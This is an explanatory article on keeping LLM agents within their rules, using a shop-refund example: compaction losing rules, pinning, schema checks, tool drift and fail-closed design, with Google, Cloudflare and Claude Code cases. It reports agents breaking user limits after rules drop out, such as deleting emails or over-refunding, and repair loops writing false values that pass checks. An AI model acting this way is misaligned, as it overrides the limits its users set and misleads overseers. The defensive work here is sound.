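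Summaries that lose the rule may also be worse in other ways, so this comparison alone could mislead. Chen therefore took summaries for GLM-5.1 and changed only whether they included the rule. The agent broke the rule in 60 percent of cases when it was missing and in none when it was restored. The agent also obeyed the rule when given the full history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the violations. But that history is short by current standards, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model would overlook a rule in 100,000 tokens.

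Compaction increased violations of company rules far more than violations of general safety norms. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for five "soft" rules, such as the spending limit or a ban on external email, but by 6 points for four "hard" norms, such as not deleting a production database or disclosing a social security number. Models learn the hard norms in training and often refuse requests to break them without being told to. They cannot have learned that this shop's limit is 100 euros, and a refund of 180 euros doesn't look wrong in itself. A safety test that covers only the hard norms would miss most of the problem.

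Chen also tested agents based on three models with summaries written by each of the three. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of cases when it worked from its own summary and in 53 percent with DeepSeek's. Chen's conclusion that the summariser drives the failure is well supported, but the agent matters too, although Chen concludes otherwise. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33 percent for Claude to 93 percent for DeepSeek. Each combination had only 15 episodes. Developers who hand compaction to a different model can lose rules that the agent's own model would have kept.

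The headline figure also depends on the summary's length limit. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the rule's survival rate fell from 88 to 23 percent and the violation rate rose from 7 to 28 percent. The main test used a tight limit, but ordinary frameworks can produce more violations. With LangMem, a memory library for agents, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 14 of 20 episodes, although it had never done so after compaction in the main test. With the AutoGen setting that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke it every time.

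The rule's position mattered as much in Chen's test as in Santos-Grueiro's replay. Compaction added no violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. Another method, which keeps the start and end of the history, prevented all violations in Chen's test, but a similar AutoGen setting lost most policies in the replay. Chen's rules were in the first turn, which this method keeps. It would remove a limit that a manager typed in halfway through.

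### Why another test found no unsafe actions

Santos-Grueiro also tested what models do when policies go missing, and recorded no unsafe proposals in 90 runs with five models. His test put the models in a different situation from Chen's, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

Santos-Grueiro used neutral requests such as "resolve the ticket", which an agent can fulfil without doing anything forbidden. The tool descriptions also contained indirect hints at the policy in all 90 runs. In a related test from the same paper, one tool was named "document_export_redacted", which by itself suggests that some exports need redaction. Chen's requests lead directly to the forbidden action, and the missing rule is usually the only reason to refuse. Even with no rule, the models in Chen's study took the forbidden action less than half the time.

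The 90 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of them. If models acted unsafely in 10 percent of such cases, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing no unsafe action in 20 independent runs.

Santos-Grueiro's supplementary tests support this explanation. With a neutral request, models disclosed a secret field from a document in 4 of 24 runs without the policy and in none of 24 with it. When the request pushed towards the forbidden action, the count without the policy rose to 7 of 24. He treats these runs as illustrations and doesn't claim that missing policies cause unsafe behaviour in general.

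The refund claim is closer to Chen's scenarios. The customer asks for 180 euros, the obvious way to help is to pay it, and a refund tool that accepts any amount doesn't show that there is a limit.

### Pinning the rules

Compaction doesn't reliably keep rules, so the software should store them separately, insert them word for word after every compaction, and check that they are still in force in the new context. Chen calls this constraint pinning. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99 percent of 84 permitted requests, compared with 90 percent when the rule was only in the history. An attacker who can add text to the agent's context can make compaction more likely to drop a rule, and can sometimes get the agent to disregard a pinned one.

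Pinning works only for rules that the software has identified as rules. The shop can enter its refund limit in the store in advance, but nobody had entered Yue's instruction. Wang and colleagues use a small language model to read each user message as it arrives, extract any lasting instruction and add it to a list, which the software attaches to every summary. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the test rules, depending on the type of history, while the summaries alone had kept 1 to 12 percent. The model did worst on rules about which actions the agent may take, the kind Yue gave, and missed about one in eight of them. The agent could show the user its list at the start of a long task, so the user can spot a missing rule before it matters.

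### Checking that the rules fit

Pinned rules can also exceed the space reserved for them. Suppose the shop reserves 2,000 tokens for policies, and during the Christmas season new rules on returns bring the total to 2,600. Software that inserts as many policies as it can will leave out 600 tokens, perhaps including the sentence about managers, and the agent will start work without any error being reported.

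Santos-Grueiro compared ways of handling rules that drop out of the context in 48 constructed cases. A stop is needless if the original text of the active policies, those that could apply to the current task, would have fitted in the context.

| Method | Continued with active policies missing | Stopped | Of these, needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert all policies, as far as they fit | 48 | 0 | 0 |
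| Insert active policies, as far as they fit | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Insert active policies, with some extra space | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Insert all policies, with a preflight check | 0 | 48 | 23 |
| Insert active policies, with a preflight check | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The preflight check turned all 25 silent failures into stops. Before the compiler adds any data, the check compares the size of the complete set of policies with the space reserved for them. If the set doesn't fit, the software stops instead of calling the model with only some of the policies. Extra space helped far less, since it only moves the point at which policies start to disappear. Selecting the right policies also matters, because a shop that requires its supplier and staff rules in every refund case will stop cases that could have gone ahead.

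The paper's first version, which Chen cites under an earlier subtitle, proposed a design called SafeContext. The current version describes a fuller pattern, ControlCapsule, which also records who issued each policy and what it applies to. In the overload test, ControlCapsule's compact form stopped 27 cases, two of them needlessly, which was no better than the simple check. Santos-Grueiro so claims no advantage for it and treats exact insertion with a preflight check as the standard that other designs have to beat.

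The task can continue after a stop. Santos-Grueiro suggests splitting the task, asking for more space, passing the case to a person or blocking only actions with outside effects. In the Christmas example, the compiler can usually take the missing 600 tokens from the 78,000 allotted to data, because shortening the conversation does less damage than shortening a rule.

Besides checking size, ordinary code can compare each pinned policy with its stored original after assembly to detect eviction or changed wording. It can also check that the customer type in the policy matches the one in the order record, which would catch the 500-euro limit appearing under a private customer's name. The compiler can then save a list of the policies it included, called a manifest, for the failure record. These checks don't detect policies that contradict each other.

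A model can also break a rule that is still in its context. In one of Santos-Grueiro's supplementary tests, six commercial models, most of them small, proposed forbidden actions in 14 percent of 168 runs with every policy intact, compared with 28 percent when truncation had removed the policies from most runs. The agent in the inbox experiment also sometimes deleted emails after the researchers had repeated the rule, which was possible because its delete tool required no separate approval.

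Rules that a program can check should therefore also be enforced outside the model. A policy engine can compare 180 euros with the limit, and an email tool can block deletions until the user confirms. Both work even if compaction has removed the rule from the context. When a rule requires judgement about whether, for example, a complaint is serious enough to deserve an exception, the text in the context may be the only protection, so pinning and the preflight check matter most for these rules.

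## Schema checks that fail, drift or pass wrong data

Like a policy engine, a schema check runs outside the model, so compaction cannot remove it. Before the refund tool runs, a validator written in ordinary code compares the agent's call with the tool's schema. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) describes a typical validator for medical records written by language models. It checks that each required field is present and has the right type, and that its value is on the allowed list, matches the required pattern and lies within the permitted range.

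Suppose a manager has approved the 180 euros for the broken parcel, which was order L-48213. The agent could write any of these calls:

| Call | Schema check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| order "L-48213", amount 180, reason "damaged" | Passes | The customer gets the money back |
| order "L-48213", amount "180 euros", no reason | Fails, because the amount is text and the reason is missing | No refund yet |
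| order "L-48231", amount 180, reason "damaged" | Passes | The shop refunds someone else's order |

The last call has two digits swapped, but L-48231 is also a well-formed order number, and nothing in the schema connects an order to the customer who is asking. Shen's validator has the same limit, since it accepts a diagnosis code that has the right format but doesn't exist. To catch the wrong order, the software has to check the shop's data to see who placed it.

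### One wrong argument

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how much harm a valid but wrong argument does. Seven models did each task twice, using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In one run, the software replaced one argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong value that the schema allowed. It might change London to Manchester, move a date by 180 days or put in another patient's number. The agent then received the result of the altered call and carried on.

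Because the tools were simulated, a program could compute the correct result of each task. The program then checked the agent's calls, any changes those calls made and the values in the final answer.

| Pairs of runs | Number | Wrong without the altered argument | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Those where the agent's calls ran and passed validation | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |

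The increase of 22 points across all pairs includes many runs in which there was nothing to alter. Gemini-2.0-Flash, for example, ran no tool at all in 165 of its 175 runs. Where the altered call did run cleanly, errors rose by 45 points, and two thirds of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have solved went wrong. (Gurram calls this second figure descriptive, because it selects pairs by what happened after the alteration.)

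In 157 of the 286 tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never corrected the mistake by repeating the call with the correct argument. The scoring counts that as an error whatever the agent then answers, but in 135 of the 157 the answer also contained values that the correct data did not support. A monitor that stopped the agent after two schema or tool errors did not help, because it acted about as often in the altered runs (3.2 percent) as in the same tasks without the alteration (3.5 percent).

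These models are now old. The prompt also left out the tools' parameter schemas, which caused many malformed calls and helps explain why half of the unaltered runs failed. A stronger agent with full schemas might notice more often that it has the weather for the wrong city. It can safely repeat a weather lookup, but if it refunds the wrong customer, the money has already been paid out by the time it notices.

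### What a validator stops and what gets through

Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, built a whole system around checks made before execution. The model, GPT-4o-mini, writes no code. It picks steps from a fixed list of 25, such as reading a file, filtering rows or saving a table, and writes a plan that connects them. A validator then runs seven checks:

1. Every step is on the list.
2. Every connection joins steps that are in the plan.
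3. The output of each step has the type that the next one needs.
4. The plan contains no loops.
5. No step is left unconnected.
6. Every step after the first has exactly one input.
7. Every required parameter is present.

If the plan passes, ordinary code turns it into a program and runs it. PlanCompiler solved 278 of 300 data-processing tasks, where solving a task meant getting a correct result in all three runs. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote their own code, solved 202 and 187.

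The validator stopped 9 of the 22 failures before execution, all of them plans that passed a database connection to a step that needed a file or a table. The other 13 ran to the end without an error and produced the wrong output. The task asked for a column named "count", but the model had put the counting into a free-text database query, which gave the column a different name. The validator checks that a query is present but not what it does, so it would also miss a more serious fault, such as a query that selected the wrong customers.

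The comparison with the other two models favors PlanCompiler, because Harikumar designed the benchmark around PlanCompiler's list of steps, one of which always names its column "count". The test software also replaced malformed or incomplete connections with a simple chain before validation, so the nine rejections may not include every faulty plan the model wrote.

### Four failures and their responses

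When a schema check does not pass, the right response depends on where the fault lies.

| Fault | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output is malformed | The amount is "180 euros" instead of 180 | Return the error to the model and let it try again once or twice |
| The retrieved data are malformed | The order record has a date where the price should be | Fetch the record again, and if it is still malformed, report it as unavailable |
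| The schema has changed since the agent was built | The refund tool now expects cents | Load the new schema and have the model write the call again |
| The validator or the schema store is unavailable | The service that checks calls times out | Try the check again, and pay nothing until it works |

The model can repair only a malformed call. If the price is missing from the order record, the model doesn't have it either, and asking for a corrected record may lead it to make one up. *RecGroupMemory* (2026) describes a shopping recommendation system that keeps invalid source records from reaching the model. When the validator is down, the call may be valid, so asking the model to rewrite it doesn't help. The software must also not treat a missing validation result as a pass.

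### A repair loop with an exit

For the malformed refund call, a bounded repair loop works like this:

1. The validator checks every field and lists all the errors. For each one it gives the field, what it found and what it expected: "amount: found text, expected a number".
2. The software sends the model the task, the rejected call, the errors and the current schema.
3. The model writes a new call, and the validator checks all of it again, since correcting one field can break another.
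4. If the second repair also fails, the loop ends. The software sends nothing to the refund tool and passes the case to a person, together with the errors.

When a tool call fails validation, telling the model what was wrong helps more than just asking it to try again. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, reworded tool descriptions, renamed fields and added similar-looking tools, then tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 200 single requests. It got 59 percent right. Asking again raised this to 61 percent, and adding a list of the available tools raised it to 62.5 percent. With the validator's errors and a repair step, it reached 79.5 percent. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points from the same changes, so there was little to repair.

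The loop never starts when a wrong call passes validation. In another of their tests, on 300 conversations, 22 of the 85 wrong calls passed validation.

Shen's results support a limit of two repairs. Three small models wrote 960 medical records, of which 854 were valid on the first attempt. The first repair fixed 77, the second 19 and the third none, which left 10 for human review. Two repairs won't be the right limit everywhere, since *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) reports that one model kept improving through six calls on a small set of games. In the shop, each further attempt makes the customer wait longer and gives the model another chance to produce a value that passes the check without being correct.

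### Correct form at the cost of content

Shen's schema shows how a repair loop could make an accurate record false. Each record has fields for whether someone has checked the patient's allergies and drug interactions, and the schema accepts only "true". A model that writes "false", perhaps accurately, gets an error, and the easiest repair is to write "true". Shen measured whether the records fitted the schema, not whether they were clinically correct, so the 99 percent that fitted it in the end could include records changed this way. A better schema would accept "false" and let a separate rule block the prescription.

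Constrained decoding prevents malformed output by blocking every token that would break the schema as the model writes. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested this on five small models and 14 tasks. All outputs became valid, up from as few as 79 percent, and their content generally improved. But one model that had to search the web and then send an email still wrote only the search call, which the schema allowed. Another wrote both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

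Larger models may gain less from constrained decoding. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it raised the share of well-formed tool calls from Qwen3-8B by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct ones by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models in the test already wrote valid calls, and their accuracy didn't change.

These experiments do not show that constraints make content worse, but other work suggests conditions under which they can. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema can leave a very small model without room to write out its reasoning. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints narrower than the real programming language, such as those that ruled out optional spaces, could reduce the number of correct programs by up to 97 percent. Schemas are therefore dangerous mainly when they forbid legitimate output.

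A confused model often writes a malformed call, which is a visible error. Constraints and repair force the call into the right form, so the same confusion can go unnoticed. Output from constrained decoding also still needs to be validated. *DConstrain* (2026) reports an audit of 305 schemas that its own software had earlier rejected. For 124 of them, XGrammar, one of the two tools Chavan used, accepted output that violated the original schema.

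### Filling in what is missing

Software can also make a malformed call pass by changing it. If the amount arrives as "180,00", with a decimal comma, a program that removes commas as thousands separators turns it into 18,000. If the amount is missing, a program might fill in the full price of the order, so a customer who was due 20 euros for a scratch receives 180. Both calls now pass validation. Refusing a malformed call causes a retry or a delay but leaves an error that someone can investigate, while a wrong guess pays out money and looks like a success.

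While Harikumar was developing PlanCompiler, its step for sorting a table had an optional direction setting with a default. When a task asked for descending order and the model left the setting out, the program sorted the wrong way and still passed the tests. Harikumar made the setting required, so the validator now rejects any plan without it.

Models also fill gaps with guesses. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 agent runs and found models guessing a database's schema instead of checking it, and replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative.

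Some conversions are harmless. In Chavan's receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98". Constrained decoding made them write numbers instead, such as 4.98, and the numbers were always correct. Software can make a conversion like this if the value has only one possible reading and the system logs the change. It should never invent a missing amount, recipient or order number.

### When the tool changes after the call

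A tool call's effect can change between when the agent writes it and when it runs. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a case in GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If an agent creates a code repository and gives only a name, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that needs a private repository and has read the description for version 1.4 can correctly leave out the "private" field. If the operators return to version 1.3 while the call is waiting for approval, the call is still valid but makes the repository public.

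Kim and Kang also had GPT-5.6 Sol write calls to a test tool, and changed the tool's default while the calls were waiting for permission. All 12 calls ran with the new default. The same could happen to a 180-euro refund that waits over the weekend for a manager's approval. If the payments team switches the unit from euros to cents on Sunday, the customer gets 1.80 euros when the manager approves the refund on Monday.

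The software should therefore store the tool's version with every waiting call and compare it with the current version just before execution. Comparing schemas is not enough, because a tool's behaviour can change while its schema stays the same. Two releases of the database tool DBHub had the same relevant description, but the older one changed data in read-only mode and the newer one rejected such changes. Saved examples of earlier calls also need a version, though *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that few systems track one.

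### Refusals over harmless changes

Strict version checks also block harmless changes. If the payments team adds an optional field for a note to the customer, an agent that rejects every changed schema needlessly stops paying refunds.

Kim and Kang's comparison partly supports this objection. They paused six GitHub calls while the server changed. After the change, three would still have created private repositories, but the other three would have created public ones. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six calls, three of them needlessly. Approving the new release as a whole let all six through, including the three that created public repositories. Their own method, which works out each call's effect from the tool's source code, completed the three harmless calls and blocked the others. But six calls are a small test, and the method needs a reviewed profile for each tool.

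Reloading the schema is often sufficient. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed their model the new schema, renamed fields alone lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points, while an extra, similar-looking tool lowered it by 4.7. Some needless refusals are unrelated to schema changes and can be fixed by improving the validator's list of accepted terms. Shen's validator rejected the dosage unit mg/kg/hour, as well as "BD", an international abbreviation for "twice daily", because its list contained only the American "BID".

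Adding fields to data that an agent only reads is usually safe. *Executable Schema Contracts* (Jonnalagedda, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system that can add to its schema but never alter existing definitions, so earlier references stay valid. When a tool performs an action, a new optional field is harmless only if its default leaves the action's effect unchanged. If a refund tool gains an optional field for the refund method and the default is store credit, old calls still pass the schema check, but customers get store credit instead of their money back.

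The shop can avoid most of this by making every field that affects the payment explicit and required. In Kim and Kang's tests, a call that stated "private: true" created a private repository under both versions. If the payments team had renamed the refund field to "amount_cents" when it switched to cents, the agent's old call would have failed validation instead of paying 1.80 euros.

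## Stopping, continuing or doing less when a check is down

A check protects the shop only while it runs. Suppose the support agent proposes to refund the 180 euros for the broken parcel, and the policy engine does not respond. The software can block the refund, let it through, or put the agent into a degraded mode.

### The argument for failing closed

The military security requirements on STIG Viewer treat a crashed check as a refusal. The argument for this has three premises:

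1. The check exists because some of the actions it covers are harmful.
2. While it is down, the software cannot tell the harmful actions from the harmless ones.
3. The operator can usually retry a blocked action later, but often cannot undo a harmful one.

If all three premises are true, the software should block every action that the check would have covered. They are true of the 180-euro refund. Some large claims are mistaken or fraudulent, which is why the shop has a limit. The software can't recognise those claims by itself, and an honest customer can still get the money tomorrow. For other checks and actions, any of the premises can be false.

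Some checks prevent only minor harm. A quota check, for example, stops one customer from using more than a fair share of a service, and the operator may suffer little if the check is down for an hour.

When a check fails, the software also usually has some information left, including whether the agent is trying to read or write and how much money is involved. It may also have a stored copy of the rules. If last night's copy sets a refund limit of 100 euros, the software can use it to send a claim for 180 euros to a manager. But if the shop lowered the limit to 50 euros this morning, the same copy would wrongly allow a refund of 80 euros. A stored copy also can't replace a check that needs live facts, such as whether the shop has already refunded the order.

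Retrying later can fail too. For example, a customer can correct a delivery address only until the van leaves. Some actions prevent harm, so blocking them lets the harm happen. And if the first attempt went through and only the confirmation got lost, a retry performs the action twice. According to Anthropic's error guide, if the connection breaks after the model has completed a tool call, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does not send the request to the model again, because that could run the same call twice. The shop can get similar protection by giving each refund request a unique number and having the payments system pay only one refund per number.

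Paying large refunds unchecked is still unwise. But the right response depends on the action as well as the check that is down, so the shop needs a way to compare the harm of a wrong action with the harm of a delay.

### A cost rule

A simple rule is to proceed only if

chance that the action is wrong × loss if it is wrong < cost of holding it

Suppose that 5 percent of the agent's proposed actions are wrong, and that holding any action until the check is working again costs the shop 4 euros in staff time and goodwill.

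| Action | Chance that it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of holding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | 0.05 | €180 | €9.00 | €4 | Hold |
| Answer "When will my parcel arrive?" | 0.05 | €2 | €0.10 | €4 | Proceed |

The 2 euros cover a second message and an apology. That figure applies only if the software has already confirmed who is asking. If the identity check is down, the agent might tell a stranger where a customer lives, and the loss would be far greater.

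The chance of a wrong action is the hardest number to estimate, especially while the check is down. On a normal day, the shop can estimate it by counting how many proposed refunds the policy engine rejects. During an outage the shop can't do this, and the old figure may no longer apply, because the fault that stopped the check can also mislead the agent. If the order database fails, the policy engine may stop because it can't look up the customer type, while the agent may read an empty refund list and conclude that nobody has paid this claim. Far more than 5 percent of the agent's proposals could then be wrong.

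It therefore helps to check how much the decision depends on the chance of error, which is uncertain. The refund breaks even at a chance of 4 ÷ 180, or about 2.2 percent. At 1 percent, the expected loss is 1.80 euros, and paying is the better choice under the rule. At 20 percent, the expected loss is 36 euros. To pay during the outage, the shop would need to be confident that the chance is below 2.2 percent, and it has no current data to support that. It can answer the delivery question without that confidence, because even an answer that was certain to be wrong would cost only 2 euros. The rule is most useful for finding actions like this, where the decision is the same whatever the chance of error.

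Expected losses are averages, so they don't show that errors tend to cluster during an outage. If the agent handles 40 claims of 180 euros while its refund list is wrongly empty, the shop could lose up to 7,200 euros in one afternoon. A shop that lets small refunds through unchecked should also cap the total amount of those refunds per outage.

The cost of holding also changes with time. Over a long weekend it might rise from 4 euros to more than 9, and the rule would then favour paying. But the rule compares only paying with waiting, and the shop can also ask a manager to decide well before that point.

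### What required checks cost in availability

A check that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 720-hour month. If refunds depend on one such check, failing closed blocks them for that long each month.

Now suppose a refund needs ten checks, covering things like the customer's identity, the order data, the policy and the tool schema. Each works 99.9 percent of the time, they fail independently, and the refund needs all ten. The share of time in which all of them work is

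0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

or 99.0 percent. Refunds are now blocked for about 7 hours a month, although every single check is as reliable as before.

A delivery question may need only two of the ten checks. Both are up 0.999² ≈ 0.998 of the time, so delivery answers are blocked for about 1.4 hours. If the software stops the whole agent whenever any check fails, they are blocked for 7 hours instead, with no gain in safety. Each action should therefore depend only on the checks it needs.

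A backup copy of a check can reduce the downtime further. If the two copies fail independently, both are down for one millionth of the time, or less than 3 seconds a month. But copies often share software and data, so one fault can stop them all.

### Two outages that began in a check

On 12 June 2025, Google's Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to a Google Cloud API is authorised and within its quota, failed in every region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's full report on the outage, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes parts of it. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control. The new code could not handle blank fields, so when a policy containing them entered the program's databases that day, the program crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.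 Google copies such policies around the world within seconds, so the failure spread to every region.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty part everywhere within 40. In one of the largest regions, full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. The outage also took down the system Google uses to report outages, so the company's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Ventrata, whose web checkout was affected, warned that some transactions might not complete.

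Google has promised to separate the parts of Service Control and make them fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. This is easy to defend for quotas, since the worst result is probably that some customers use too much for a few hours. Failing open on authorisation could let strangers read private data, and it is unclear from the report whether the promise covers authorisation.

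Other operators choose differently, even for checks on usage. Some companies connect Claude Code to its model through a gateway that enforces a spending cap. According to Anthropic, the gateway blocks a request if it cannot read its spending records. That may suit a company that worries more about an unlimited bill than about interrupting its programmers' work.

The second outage was at Cloudflare, whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a change in database permissions on 18 November 2025. The change duplicated entries in a file that lists the traits Cloudflare's bot detector looks for. The software normally used about 60 traits and allowed at most 200, and the new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the program that passes requests on to websites, and they failed in different ways.

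The newer version crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running without an error but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots also turned away many human visitors. The older version's failure is more worrying for anyone designing an agent, because it hid the broken check by replacing a missing verdict with a default value that looked like a real one.

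Other Cloudflare services responded to the same outage in ways that suited them better. The email filter lost one of its sources on senders' reputations but kept delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers. Access, which controls who can open a company's internal applications, failed closed. People whose login failed never reached the application, while those already logged in could carry on. Letting through a few extra spam messages is reasonable if it keeps email working, but few companies would want to let people into internal applications without identifying them.

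Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan after this outage and a shorter one in December, concludes that a failed bot detector should not have stopped traffic. The program that read the file should have fallen back on tested default settings. If the detector failed anyway, the proxy should have let requests through with an acceptable provisional score. In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare says its systems now first keep the last configuration that worked, which it calls "fail stale". If there is none, they fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot detection system fails open.

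Both reports are good evidence that blocking can do serious harm, but they are a limited guide for agents. Both companies sell availability, so they have strong reasons to count blocked requests as the main harm. Neither had deliberately chosen to fail closed in these cases, since the programs crashed. A website that lets a bot view a page can usually block its next visit, whereas a shop may not recover 180 euros from a fraudster. The outages show that one broken check should not stop unrelated work, but not that payments should go ahead unchecked.

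### Actions that must keep working

If a robot's checks fail while it is pressing on someone's arm, blocking every further action leaves the person trapped. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a failure policy for robots that use a language model to plan their actions. A gate outside the model compares each action with a mission that the operator has signed.

For ordinary actions, the gate fails closed. It rejects the action if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, a field is missing, a value comes from a source that isn't allowed to set it, the robot's state is out of date, the mission registry has an error, or the policy checker itself fails. It returns a reason code and may request clarification or a newly signed mission from the operator.

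A small set of emergency actions can stay available, such as stopping movement, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking for human help. A separate policy, approved in advance, sets narrow conditions for each action. Even an action that seems safe needs these conditions. In an early trial, the main gate approved an unwanted return to base because nobody had written into the mission that the robot should return only when its battery was low.

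The robot's controller must also never carry out the model's raw command just because the gate has crashed. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore want every command to pass through the gate. The policy is sensible, but they have not tested it. Their experiments only measure the decisions of a working gate, and their proofs leave out power failures and other losses of service.

For the support agent, the equivalent of the emergency set is passing a case to a person, telling the customer about a delay, and pausing a parcel on its way to the wrong address. The pause needs conditions too. It might apply only to the customer's own orders and expire after a day.

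### Claude Code without its classifier

Claude Code is a widely documented example of an agent that does less when a check is down. In its auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the software first applies the user's fixed rules, then approves read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions such as protected files. It sends nearly everything else, mostly shell commands and network operations, to the classifier.

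When Claude Code's classifier is unavailable, actions that need it do not run, but reading and most editing can continue. The model receives a message about the failure and usually tries again. If the retries keep failing, Anthropic recommends continuing with read-only tasks and returning to the blocked action later. This amounts to a degraded mode, which needs no separate switch because Claude Code already sorts actions by whether they need the check.

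In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews Claude Code's actions. When the server gives no verdict, Claude Code denies the action "rather than run it unreviewed". After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the agent. A user at the keyboard sees a warning and can restart the count by sending another message. An unattended run ends with an error. Earlier versions denied each action but never stopped, so an agent could keep proposing actions that could not run. Ending with an error is better for an unattended job because whoever started it learns that the work is unfinished.

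The response can also depend on whether a user is present. Sometimes a conversation is too long for the classifier to review and the software can't shorten it. In an interactive session, Claude Code then asks the user to approve the action. In an unattended run, the agent skips the action and continues with the rest of its work.

Claude Code is more permissive when a subagent, a helper agent that handles part of a task, finishes its work. The classifier normally reviews the work and the final report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The model then decides whether to verify, and it may not act on the note, as often happened with the age labels in *TRAP*. The main agent's own actions go through the usual checks, which limits the danger, but the shop should not rely on a note for a refund.

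Anthropic also distinguishes a missing verdict from a refusal. If another safety filter blocks the classifier's request, the model receives a message that its action has not been judged unsafe and that it should continue with other tasks. Before version 2.1.225, it received the same message as for a real refusal. An agent that mistakes an outage for a refusal may tell a customer with a valid claim that the shop has rejected it.

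### From fault to response

The cost rule and these examples lead to the responses below for the support agent. "Hold" means the software keeps the request and tells the customer about the delay.

| What is broken | Answering a question | A change that the shop can undo, such as a new delivery date | Paying a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identity check | Give general information only | Hold | Hold |
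| Order data are missing, partial or out of date | Use the complete records and mention the gap | Hold until the order record is complete | Hold until the order record is complete |
| A policy is missing from the context | Answer questions of fact, but not about what the shop allows | Restore the policy and assemble the context again | Restore the policy and assemble the context again |
| The tool schema has changed | Answer as usual | Load the new schema and have the model write the call again | Load the new schema, write the call again and repeat the policy check |
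| The policy engine | Answer as usual | Apply a recent stored copy of the rules and log the change for review | Pass the case to a manager |
| The context compiler | Send a fixed message about the delay, without calling the model | Hold | Hold |

If two faults occur together, the software should apply the stricter response. In every row, it can still pass a case to a person and tell the customer about the delay.

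The delivery date shows why it is useful to separate writes the shop can undo from those it can't. If the stored rules turn out to be old, an employee can move the delivery back, and the customer has lost little. The employee can't do this once the van has left, so the software has to judge whether a change is reversible when it makes the change. Some writes only look reversible, such as a false note in the customer's file. Deleting the note takes seconds, but the agent may already have used it to decide another claim.

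### Setting the mode outside the model

Ordinary code has to detect the fault and choose the response, because the model can't be relied on to change its own behaviour when it has no sign that anything is wrong, as can happen when it receives partial data.

An instruction such as "pay no refunds until the policy engine is back" is not enough either, because it can disappear during compaction, as Summer Yue believes hers did. Anthropic warns that the classifier can lose limits a user states in conversation, because it rereads them from the conversation at every check and compaction can remove the message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software applies in every permission mode.

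In the shop, the software can enforce the degraded mode in two places. It can remove the refund tool from the model's tool list, which prevents pointless calls. It can also have the gateway reject refund calls, which works even if the model still has an old description of the tool in its context. The model should get a short notice of what is unavailable so that it can explain the problem correctly to the customer, but refunds stay blocked even if the notice gets lost.

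Blocking one action and changing the mode need different triggers. If the policy engine doesn't respond to one refund request, the software should block that refund at once and retry the check a few seconds later. Changing the mode after every brief timeout would disrupt conversations that need no refund. Three failures within a minute might be a reasonable trigger for changing the mode, and a check that fails rarely but for long periods might need only two.

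### Leaving a degraded mode

One successful check does not show that an outage is over. During Cloudflare's outage, its systems produced a new configuration file every five minutes. At first only some of the files were bad, so the network recovered and then failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. An agent that returned to full powers after the first success would have regained and lost its refund tool repeatedly. The software should wait for a run of successes that lasts longer than any regular cycle in the systems behind the check.

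The software should also test the check with cases whose correct answers are already known. The policy engine should allow a test refund of 50 euros and refuse one of 500, without paying either. A test that only checks for a response would have passed Cloudflare's older proxy, which gave every visitor the same score. The software needs one case on each side of the refund limit to detect both an engine that refuses everything and one that allows everything.

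The held requests then need to be released gradually. Cloudflare's customer dashboard became slow and partly unavailable again after the main repair, because a backlog of logins and retries overwhelmed it. At Google, the restarting programs lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits longer after every failure and adds a random delay so that they don't all try again at once. The shop can use the same method for retries and release its held refunds a few at a time.

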